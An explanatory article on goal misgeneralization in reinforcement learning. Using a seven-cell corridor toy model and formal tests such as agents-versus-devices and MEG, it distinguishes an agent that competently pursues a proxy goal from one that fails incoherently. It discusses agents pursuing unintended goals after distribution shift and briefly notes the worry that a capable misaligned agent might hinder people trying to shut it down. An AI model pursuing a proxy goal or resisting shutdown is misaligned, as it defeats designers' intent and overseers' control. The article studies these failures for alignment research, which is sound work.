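# When formal models predict competent proxy pursuit rather than incoherent failure under distribution shift

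## What are the two ways an agent can fail in a new environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to earn as much reward as possible. Designers can rarely train an agent on every situation it will meet, so it often has to work in surroundings that differ from those it learned in. Some agents cope with the change, but others fail in one of two ways. An agent can stop doing anything sensible, or it can skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

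Math can partly answer which of the two failures to expect. Researchers have built toy models, small enough to solve on paper, where we can state exactly what the agent learned, what changed in its environment and what it does next. Understanding these models requires a few definitions.

### Decision processes, levels and goals

The standard framework is the Markov decision process, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the present situation. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, under the Markov property, this description must capture everything about the past that still influences the future. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state, either by picking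 one action outright or by giving each action a probability.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count more than later ones. The reward on the first step counts in full, the reward on the second is multiplied by γ, the reward on the third by γ², and so on. The sum of these discounted rewards over an episode is its return. Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the return can vary between episodes, so training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

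A single decision process describes only one environment, so a theory of new environments needs a family of decision processes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call each member of the family a level. For example, a level could be one of the maze layouts a generator can produce. Levels come from one probability distribution in training and another in deployment, and this change is the distribution shift.

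They also keep the reward function separate from the world, so that they can score the same behaviour against more than one goal. For a policy π in a level θ, the expected return under a reward function R is

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that R gives at step t, counting from 0. It can depend on the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the state that follows. Regret is the shortfall of that figure from the best that any policy could achieve in the same level under the same goal:

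$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

The true goal is the reward function that training uses and that the designers intend. (Designers can also write down the wrong reward, but that is a separate problem, because an agent may then learn exactly what training taught it and still not do what they want.) A proxy goal is a different reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not after the shift. A distinguishing level is one in which some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is clearly suboptimal for the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made this definition run only from proxy to true goal, because they want to know whether practice in a level would discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy. Practice would never do that in a level where every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the true goal.

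### A corridor with one coin

An agent is in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. It starts in cell 3, the middle, and moves one cell left or right at each step. The episode ends when it reaches either end. A coin lies at one end, and the only reward is 1 for reaching it. The discount factor is 0.9. The coin is always in cell 6 during training and in cell 0 during the test. The agent can see the coin, so a state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell. The agent stops learning before the test begins.

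In training, the agent reaches the coin in three steps to the right. It receives the reward on the third step, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81, the highest possible. This walk is optimal for both the true goal, which rewards reaching the coin, and a proxy goal, which rewards reaching cell 6 whether or not anything is there. No amount of training on this level therefore favours one goal over the other. The test level is a distinguishing level because the best policy for the proxy goal now leads the agent away from the coin, incurring a regret of 0.81 on the true goal.

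In the test, a trained agent might turn round and walk left to the coin. It might instead walk steadily to the right end and finish in an empty cell. This is competent proxy pursuit, behaviour that scores well on the proxy goal and badly on the true one. Or it might pace between two cells or step at random. This is incoherent failure, behaviour that scores well on no plausible goal.

| Behaviour in the test | Expected return, true goal | Expected return, proxy goal | Name |
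|---|---|---|---|
| Walks left to the coin | 0.81 | 0 | Success |
| Walks right to the empty end | 0 | 0.81 | Competent proxy pursuit |
| Steps left or right at random | 0.26 | 0.26 | Incoherent failure |
| Paces back and forth forever | 0 | 0 | Incoherent failure |

The random walker reaches the coin half the time, but it needs nine steps on average to reach either end, so discounting reduces its return. It still scores higher than the purposeful walker on the true goal, 0.26 to 0. The agent that paces forever and the agent that walks to the wrong end both score 0 on the true goal. They differ only in the table's proxy column, and someone has to think of the proxy before they can fill that column in.

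### How researchers came to separate the two failures

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018, before the current names were in use, distinguished benign failures from malign ones. A failure is benign if the agent does not act capably in the new situation, and malign if it acts capably towards an objective that nobody intended.

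A year later, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described the malign case for a learned model that itself searches for actions scoring high on some internal objective. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. In the second case, they write, the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not. They expected such a system to stay coherent after a shift because it computes its behaviour from its objective. They acknowledged in a footnote that this was an assumption, and that nobody knew whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for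 coherent behaviour.

*2-D Robustness*, a short note by Vlad Mikulik (2019) from the same collaboration, divides robustness into two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment. Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the amount of performance a system keeps when conditions change. Mikulik argued that more robustness is not always good, because if a system's alignment will not survive a shift, its owners may prefer that its competence not survive either. He conceded that the drop in performance on the intended objective is easy to measure, while the two axes had no obvious measurements.

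The current terms date from 2022. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of competent proxy pursuit, using simple video games that included CoinRun, on which the corridor example is based. An earlier version of their paper called it "objective robustness failure"; they took the newer term, "goal misgeneralization", from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Incoherent failure, in these terms, is a failure of capability generalization. Hubinger and colleagues had defined the problem by what goes on inside the agent, whereas both 2022 papers define it by behaviour. Under their definition, the agent acts as though it were optimizing the wrong goal, and Shah and colleagues state explicitly that it need not contain any representation of that goal. This made the idea testable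 on ordinary neural networks, but left open why a network without any internal objective should behave as if it had one in an environment it has never seen.

Shah and colleagues made one agent fail in both ways. The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It trained alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly, so it learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent steered past obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the new bot from sphere to sphere and kept doing so even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

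### Why the difference matters

The scores in that experiment show the asymmetry. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the skilful follower scored well below zero. Even so, the harm was limited because the worst outcome in the corridor is an empty cell. Langosco and colleagues argue that in a richer world, an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas one that has lost its skill can cause harm only by accident. Mikulik also worries that a capable enough agent with the wrong objective might hinder people who try to shut it down.

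Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalize the asymmetry by comparing two ways of acting without knowing what the designer wants. One agent runs a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's preferences, such as an untrained neural network. The other knows the world perfectly and maximizes a reward function unrelated to those preferences. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by the untrained network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary function of its camera images would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. They place their threshold for catastrophe between the expected values of the two approaches, and they study settings in which maximizing the unrelated reward has a far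 lower expected value than running the uninformed policy.

They assume, rather than derive, that the incompetent agent is harmless. This assumption suits cases where doing damage takes skill, such as their example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, where random edits would hardly ever pass review. It suits much less well an agent that already controls something dangerous, where flailing is enough to do harm. Their agent also maximizes a reward that its designer specified badly, whereas competent proxy pursuit starts from a correct reward. The comparison still applies, because the damage depends on what the agent ends up maximizing and not on how it came to do so. A more serious difference is that their agent knows its environment perfectly, and a distribution shift puts such knowledge in doubt. The argument establishes that competent pursuit of a wrong goal can be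 the worse failure, but not how often agents remain competent after a shift.

### One claim, two readings

Many researchers think that capabilities usually generalize further than goals. If a trained agent is moved far enough from its training conditions, they expect it to still act competently but no longer pursue the intended goal.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares called this one of the most central technical challenges in aligning advanced AI. He used the word "alignment" for what the toy models represent as a true goal. He said the claim holds once capabilities have begun to generalize really well. With that condition, the claim can be read in two ways, which need different evidence.

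On the conditional reading, an agent that stays competent after a shift may still pursue the wrong goal. In the corridor example, this means only that an agent that walks purposefully in the test may walk to the empty end. This reading doesn't cover how often agents stay competent, and one clear example is enough to show that the failure is possible. A stronger version would give the probability of a wrong goal among agents that stay competent, which requires counting those agents.

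The comparative reading makes the stronger claim that skill survives wider shifts than the goal does. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, defends a version of this claim, arguing that a model which acts smart in training will usually act smart elsewhere, but that acting in line with human values carries over less reliably. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the case for this ordering alongside the case for the reverse, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities.

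Testing the comparative reading in the corridor would require several changes besides moving the coin, such as lengthening the corridor, repainting it or mirroring the agent's view. For each change, one would record whether the agent still acted with purpose and whether it still went for the coin. One would also need a way to rank the changes by size, because the result can depend on the ranking. For example, the agent that Shah and colleagues studied lost its skill when they flipped its view but kept it when they swapped its partner, so whether its skill outlasted its goal depends on which change counts as larger.

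## How can an observer tell a competently pursued proxy from incoherent failure?

An observer needs a rule for recognizing competence before counting how often agents stay competent after a shift. In the corridor example, only the score on the proxy goal distinguished the purposeful walker from the agent that paces forever. But an observer who may pick any proxy after watching the agent will always find one that fits its behavior.

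### Every policy is optimal for some goal

If a reward function gives 0 for everything, every policy is optimal, including stepping at random. Even if constant rewards are excluded, any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 whenever the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. Under the reward function that matches its policy, the pacing agent receives 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and any agent that behaves differently gets less.

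Pacing can be optimal even without a contrived goal. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the corridor, pacing is optimal because reaching either end stops the reward. Whether the pacing agent has failed incoherently therefore depends on whether "stay in the corridor" counts as a plausible goal.

Saying that an agent pursues some goal is uninformative unless the observer restricts which goals count. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that any measure of goal-directedness has to deal with this problem. They mention that the observer can either allow only goals about certain variables, excluding the agent's own actions, or penalize complicated goals.

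### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in describing a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which optimizes some function. Every physical system fits both descriptions, so they ask which one predicts its behaviour better. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newtonian physics directly predicts its parabolic path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. The agent description is better for the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network can play well as a purely reactive policy, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

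Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on this test. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent observed and did in one run. The probability of τ under each kind of explanation is a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here R ranges over reward functions and d over devices. The weights η are priors, which the observer fixes before seeing the trajectory and which sum to 1. The term for a device is just the probability that it would produce τ. The term for an agent needs an assumption about how something with goal R behaves, and a popular choice is the maximum-entropy likelihood,

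$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\propto\exp(R(\tau)),$$

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, but poor ones remain possible, so a clumsy agent can still count as an agent. The prior is what keeps the test from being empty. A goal tailored to one trajectory fits it perfectly, but it shares its prior weight with a vast number of equally odd goals.

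Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for the trajectories it produces in the test environment. An observer who starts with even odds can turn the comparison into a probability of agency:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

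The corridor is too simple for this test. Suppose a device ignores what it sees and steps right with a fixed probability q, where q is uniform on [0, 1]. It takes three steps to the right with probability ∫q³dq = 1/4. Now suppose an agent wants to reach either the left or the right end, with equal prior weight, and steps towards its goal with a fixed probability 1 − ε, where ε is also uniform on [0, 1]. Its probability of taking three steps to the right is ½∫(1 − ε)³dε + ½∫ε³dε, which is also 1/4. The probability of agency is therefore 0.5, so the walker does not satisfy Definition 2.1, which requires a strict inequality. A longer corridor would not help, because an agent heading for one end and a device with a fixed reflex would still take the same step in every cell. To distinguish them, the observer needs a layout with turns, where reaching one place takes different moves from different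 positions.

### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in such a layout, a 20-by-20 grid, using scripted trajectories instead of training agents to produce them. The trajectory for competent proxy pursuit takes the shortest path to the goal's old location after the goal has moved. The trajectory for capability failure starts somewhere unfamiliar and moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the route from training, it follows that route to the goal.

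They also replaced the maximum-entropy likelihood with a simpler one, in which an agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. They averaged this likelihood over all values of ε. Each accessible square was a possible goal with equal prior weight. The devices' only input was the type of cell directly in front of them. In the results below, a lower negative log-likelihood means a better explanation.

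| Scripted behaviour | Agent, −ln p | Device, −ln p | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training location | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The probability for proxy pursuit follows from the two figures in its row:

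$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{-14.1}}{e^{-14.1}+e^{-30}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-15.9}}\approx 0.9999999,$$

which matches the table once cut to four decimal places. The same sum for the random mover gives 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.047 instead of 0.0674. Rounding can explain this, since a gap of 2.63 gives 0.0674 and two figures rounded to whole numbers can hide any gap between 2 and 4.

The test identifies proxy pursuit much more decisively than incoherent failure. The odds that the random mover is a device are only about 14 to 1. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for a system that moved at random for 100 steps, with scores of 141.64 for the device and 144.11 for the agent (lower is better) and a probability of agency of 0.08. The margin is small because neither explanation predicts random steps well. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was far more clearly a device, at 18.01 against 37.48,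 so the device class includes rigid habit as well as incoherent movement.

The experimenters wrote the trajectories to fit the categories, so the check shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but not how often trained networks produce them.

### Could the agent have reached the true goal?

Definition 2.1 depends only on what the agent does in the test, while Shah and colleagues also consider what it could do. They count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training from scratch. Under their definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it has the capabilities that the true goal requires in the test setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal. If it lacks those capabilities, they call this a capability failure. They rely on judgement to guard against empty goals, asking that their examples involve a non-trivial task on which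 the model scores close to the best possible.

The two definitions can disagree. For example, an agent is trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, then tested in one where the cheese is on an island. It can reach the island only by swimming, which it has never practised and cannot learn quickly. The agent runs expertly to the top right corner. Under Definition 2.1, this is goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and a goal explains the agent's path far better than a reflex does. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because the agent could not have reached the cheese whatever it was pursuing. Their capability condition helps to explain the low reward, but an observer who wants to know whether the agent still steers skilfully towards an unintended place should call this competent proxy pursuit.

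The capability condition also depends on how much tuning counts as quick. In one of Shah and colleagues' toy examples, an assistant books flights using three adjustable weights, for cost, stops and night flights. If quick tuning means changing those weights directly, as they assume, someone could make the assistant choose the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no weight for daytime legs. A neural network has no such obvious boundary between what quick tuning can and can't change, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

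### Measuring the degree of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), replaces the choice between agent and device with a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a reward function R, they consider a family of policies $\pi_\beta$, each as random as possible for the return it achieves. The parameter β runs from 0, which is purely random, towards infinity, which is optimal. Negative values describe policies that avoid reward. In a Markov decision process with |A| possible actions, the score is

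$$\text{MEG}_R(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

In their example, a mouse stands between two places where cheese is equally likely to appear, and moves once, left or right. The reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts that rate. The average log-probability of its moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69.

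Now suppose the mouse was trained with the cheese always on the right, and it still runs right every time. It gets the cheese half the time, so the cheese goal predicts its moves no better than chance, and MEG for that goal is 0. A reward for being at the right-hand end predicts every move, and its MEG is 0.69. A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0 for both goals.

Unlike the agents-and-devices test, MEG requires no prior over goals, and its score does not depend on the units of reward. With that test's likelihood, exp(R(τ)), a trajectory that earns one more unit of reward is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and doubling every reward raises that factor to 7.4. An arbitrary choice of scale can therefore change how purposeful the same behaviour looks. Under MEG, halving β cancels the doubling. MEG also drops as a goal becomes easier to satisfy by accident. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged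 the goal region in a small gridworld, the optimal policy's MEG with respect to the true reward fell.

MEG compares goal-based explanations of behavior only with random action, not with reflexes. A system that runs in circles can therefore score positively for a reward that favors the cells on its circuit, although Orseau and colleagues' test classifies it as a device. MEG also scores reliably avoiding a target as highly as reliably reaching it, unless the observer makes the score negative for worse-than-random performance, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest in a footnote.

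### Allowing for limited ability

A weak agent may try hard and still score badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures, including the two above, do not separate an agent's goal from its capability. They define goal-directedness as the share of its available skill that an agent uses:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{V^R(\pi)-V^R(\pi_0)}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}V^R(\pi')-V^R(\pi_0)},$$

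where π₀ acts at random and Π_c contains the policies with the agent's level c of relevant capabilities. In the corridor, if the agent is still able to turn round, the walker scores (0 − 0.26)/(0.81 − 0.26) = −0.47 for the coin and 1 for the right-hand end. The pacing agent scores −0.47 for both, and the random walker 0 for both.

Everitt and colleagues applied the measure to language models by giving them tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. They tested the component skills separately, simulated how well a model would do if it used them fully, and compared this with its actual result. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 did worse than the simulation, often because they took too few measurements. These models pursued the goal they had been given without fully using their skills, which is neither competent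 proxy pursuit nor incoherence.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, navigate gridworlds. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew and the walls became denser. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. An observer who saw only the moves might therefore conclude that the model had lost its purpose when it was making moves that were sensible given its own map.

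Some of the model's errors also took it towards an object it didn't need. In a grid with a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. This pattern would not be visible from a success rate alone.

### Where the tests break down

Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. In their gridworld figures, a different prior would overturn a judgement of incoherence much more easily than a judgement of proxy pursuit. To reverse the verdict that the agent pursued a proxy, an observer would have to cut the prior weight of the goals that explain its path by a factor of e^15.9, about 8 million. The verdict that the random mover was incoherent would be reversed if the observer raised the weight of the goals that happened to fit its path by a factor of about 14.

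Orseau and colleagues also considered priors over all computable devices, giving shorter programs more weight. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so a device explanation is never worse than an agent explanation by more than a fixed amount. Penalizing slow programs weakens this effect but can make everything look like an agent instead. To counter that, they suggest penalizing complex goals more heavily. They accept that the result is a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

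In large environments, the sums over goals and devices become intractable. MEG avoids the sum over goals, but it still has to search for the best one, and when a neural network represents the candidate goals, the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound on the score. The score also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer records only whether the right-running mouse gets the cheese, the mouse scores 0 under every possible goal, just like a random mouse. If the observer includes the agent's own actions, every policy that picks definite actions gets the maximum score, so the measure can't distinguish between these policies.

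In practice, researchers often name the proxy by hand. Langosco and colleagues did this in their game experiments, where they considered it enough to show that one plausible proxy existed. Naming the proxy by hand avoids the computation but may miss an obscure proxy, so counts of incoherent failure made this way will tend to include some competent pursuit of goals that nobody thought of.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, raises the related difficulty that a wrong goal can look like a loss of skill. A system that has learned to spot tumours by the rulers photographed next to them will fail to predict malignancy on more varied images, and judged by accuracy alone, it looks incompetent. Shah and colleagues treat this case as goal misgeneralization, with "detect rulers" as the proxy. An experimenter could confirm this by testing the system on harmless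 lesions with rulers and malignant ones without, but would first have to suspect that the system relies on rulers.

Hadshar also notes that behaviour cannot show whether a system has learned a goal at all, but suggests that this may not matter, because a system that acts as if misaligned is functionally misaligned. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue partly that goals come at different levels of detail. A mouse that reaches the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or simply to stop being hungry. This is a serious problem for identifying the goal, but less so for telling the two failures apart, since a mouse that pursues any of the three is behaving coherently.

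The level of detail matters more when the observer wants to predict what the agent will do next, and even a precisely known goal may not be enough. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximizes a known quantity and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to know which it will prefer for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. They construct two internal models of the world that agree on everything observable in training. Under one, the first treatment works for four in five of the new patients and the second for one in five. Under the other, the first works for two in five and the second for four in five. Since the AI could have either model, the observer can't tell which treatment it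 will prefer, even knowing its goal and its record of competence.

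## Which parts of an agent must still work for it to stay competent?

Behavioural tests classify an agent's failure after it happens. Predicting which failure a shift will cause requires knowing what the agent has learned and how much of it still holds in the new environment. This is easiest for a planner, an agent that chooses actions by searching for a plan it expects to score well, because it stores its model of the world separately from its goal.

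### A planner's separate models

A planner has a transition model, which predicts the state that follows each action, and a reward model, which scores the predicted states. The reward model can be as simple as a weighted sum of features. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a real example, PlaNet, which learns both models and a third that estimates the current state from the agent's observations. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected rewards for each and refines its plan.

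Ngo et al. use agents that plan with a transition model and a reward model to explain why incoherent failure and competent proxy pursuit need different remedies. A better transition model will usually make incoherent failure less likely. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

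In the corridor test, a planner that pursues cell 6 with a useless transition model can do no better than the random walker, which reaches the coin half the time. With a perfect transition model, the planner never reaches the coin.

### The simulation lemma

A planner can tolerate some error in its transition model. The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how much return the planner can lose because of that error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) credits the lemma to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh and gives a short proof and a sharper version.

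We score the agent on the proxy goal, with every reward between 0 and 1, and assume that its reward model matches that goal exactly and only its transition model is wrong. In each state, let P be the real probabilities of the next states and P̂ the probabilities the model predicts. Their L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between them, and we assume it never exceeds e. For example, if a step always succeeds but the model predicts a 0.05% chance that the agent stays where it was, the distance is 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.001.

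Now fix a policy π. Let V(s) be the proxy return it really earns from state s, and V̂(s) the return that the model predicts. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s')-\hat P(s')\big)V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big).$$

All returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Because P and P̂ both sum to 1, subtracting the midpoint of this range from every V(s′) doesn't change the first sum. After the subtraction, no value is further than 1/(2(1 − γ)) from zero, so the first sum is at most e/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is an average of prediction errors, which cannot exceed the largest such error, D. Therefore

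$$D\le\frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The planner adopts whichever policy has the highest predicted return. Its model may underrate the best policy by up to D and overrate the chosen one by up to D, so the choice can cost it up to 2D:

$$\text{loss of proxy return}\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.001, this bound is 0.0009/0.01 = 0.09. The maximum possible return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the planner is guaranteed to fall short of the best it could do by less than 1% of that maximum.

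The constant in the bound depends on what determines the reward. Lobel and Parr assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. In the corridor it also depends on the cell the agent enters, so an error in predicting the next cell also causes an error in the immediate reward. The γ in the numerator then disappears, and the bound becomes 0.1. But the corridor gives a reward of at most 1, and only once per episode, so no return exceeds 1, and the same argument gives a tighter bound of e/(1 − γ) = 0.01.

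A planner that looks further ahead needs a more accurate model. With e still at 0.001, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the possible loss from 0.9% to 9.9% of the maximum return. For large errors the standard bound is too pessimistic, because it allows the misplaced probability to total more than 1. Lobel and Parr track how far the real and predicted distributions over states overlap, and obtain the smallest possible bound on D. Doubling that bound gives a possible loss of 0.0896 in the example with γ = 0.9, almost the same as before. With e = 0.1, their bound allows a loss of 6.2 out of 10 and the standard bound allows 9, so neither guarantees much competence.

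### When accurate planning serves a proxy

The derivation doesn't use the true goal, so the bound doesn't limit the loss on that goal. Covering the true goal requires an extra term for errors in the reward model, which is 2r/(1 − γ) if the reward model is never off by more than r. A reward model that is off by 0.001 everywhere therefore adds at most 0.02 to the loss. The proxy in the corridor is off by 1 at each end, which makes the term 20. Since no return exceeds 10, the bound then places no useful limit on the loss.

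*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that reward errors are less severe in this bound than transition errors. The contribution of a reward error grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while that of a transition error grows with the square of the horizon. The lemma therefore gives no reason to think that a planner's skill is more robust than its goal. Anyone who believes that capabilities generalize further than goals has to argue that a shift usually causes much larger errors in the reward model than in the transition model.

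Even a large reward error may be harmless. If the coin is worth 1 and the reward model gives it 0.5, the planner still walks to the coin. Competent proxy pursuit requires a reward error that changes which plan looks best, so that every plan the reward model ranks near the top does clearly worse on the true goal. The agent will then pursue the proxy competently if its transition error stays small wherever it goes after the shift, it recognizes its current state, and it searches well enough to find one of those plans. An agent that suddenly sees its world upside down may fail to recognize its state even though its transition model is intact.

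The lemma assumes a small transition error in every state, but the proof requires it only along two routes, the one the planner takes and the best one for its goal. Suppose the controls are reversed only in cell 4, and the planner doesn't know. A planner that pursues the coin in cell 0 never enters cell 4 and earns the full 0.81. A planner that pursues cell 6 steps right into cell 4, presses right again, lands back in cell 3 and repeats this forever, so one local error turns competent proxy pursuit into incoherent failure. Predictions along the best route must also be accurate, because a planner that wrongly expects a locked door there will avoid that route, even if its predictions along the route it takes are all correct.

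The survey also gives a version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on its training data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. This helps to explain why a proxy can be easy to pursue competently. In the corridor, the trained agent only steps right, from cells 3, 4 and 5. Pursuing cell 6 in the test repeats those steps, while pursuing the coin requires steps to the left from cells 3, 2 and 1, which the agent may not have tried since early in training. The proxy therefore keeps the agent where its transition model has been trained most. Other proxies could lead it somewhere unfamiliar, and neither version of the lemma gives a guarantee for an agent with no usable knowledge of the new environment.

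Learned transition models break down when familiar states and actions are combined in unfamiliar ways. The benchmark *AnyGoal* (2026) tests them on combinations that are rare in expert demonstrations, and models from several families consistently failed. In one environment, Push-T, a model responded too weakly to changes in the agent's action in regions where the data were biased, which suggests that it had learned shortcuts instead of reusable dynamics. A transition model can thus learn false regularities from training, just as a reward model can.

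### Wrong goal or wrong controls?

A transition model can be completely wrong without making the agent look incoherent. Suppose someone swaps the corridor's controls, so that pressing left moves the agent right and vice versa. The planner has stopped learning, so it makes the same mistake in every cell. With the coin in cell 0, its return on the true goal is as follows.

| Reward model | Controls as expected | Controls secretly swapped |
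|---|---|---|
| Right: reach the coin | 0.81 | 0 |
| Wrong: reach cell 6 | 0 | 0.81 |

The planner with the right goal and swapped controls presses left at every step and ends in the empty cell 6. It visits the same cells as a planner with the wrong goal and working controls. Both earn 0.81 on the proxy goal, so judged by behaviour, both count as competent proxy pursuit, although only one has a wrong goal. When the goal is wrong and the controls are swapped, the two errors cancel and the agent collects the coin by accident.

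One trajectory therefore isn't enough to identify the cause, even with a record of which buttons the agent pressed. An agent that presses left and moves right may be pursuing the coin without knowing about the swap, or pursuing cell 6 while knowing about it.

Starting the agent in other cells would not help, because both failing planners would still walk right. Moving the coin back to cell 6 while leaving the controls as they are does help. The table shows which way each planner walks.

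| Reward model and controls | Coin in cell 0 | Coin in cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right goal, controls as expected | Left | Right |
| Right goal, controls swapped | Right | Left |
| Wrong goal, controls as expected | Right | Right |
| Wrong goal, controls swapped | Left | Left |

Each combination produces a different pair of walks, so two levels are enough to tell these four apart, but not if the observer also considers other goals. An agent that avoids coins and has working controls walks right and then left, as does the planner with the correct goal and swapped controls. In a corridor, reversing the goal has the same effect as reversing the controls. A two-dimensional grid would separate them if the fault could affect only left and right. If the coin were straight above, the planner with swapped controls would still walk up to it, and the agent that avoids coins would walk away.

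Letting the agent keep learning would also help. After one surprising step, a planner with the right goal could correct its transition model, turn around in cell 4 and reach the coin on its fifth step, for a return of 0.9⁴ = 0.66. A planner pursuing cell 6 would have no reason to turn.

### Competence under many shifts requires a causal model

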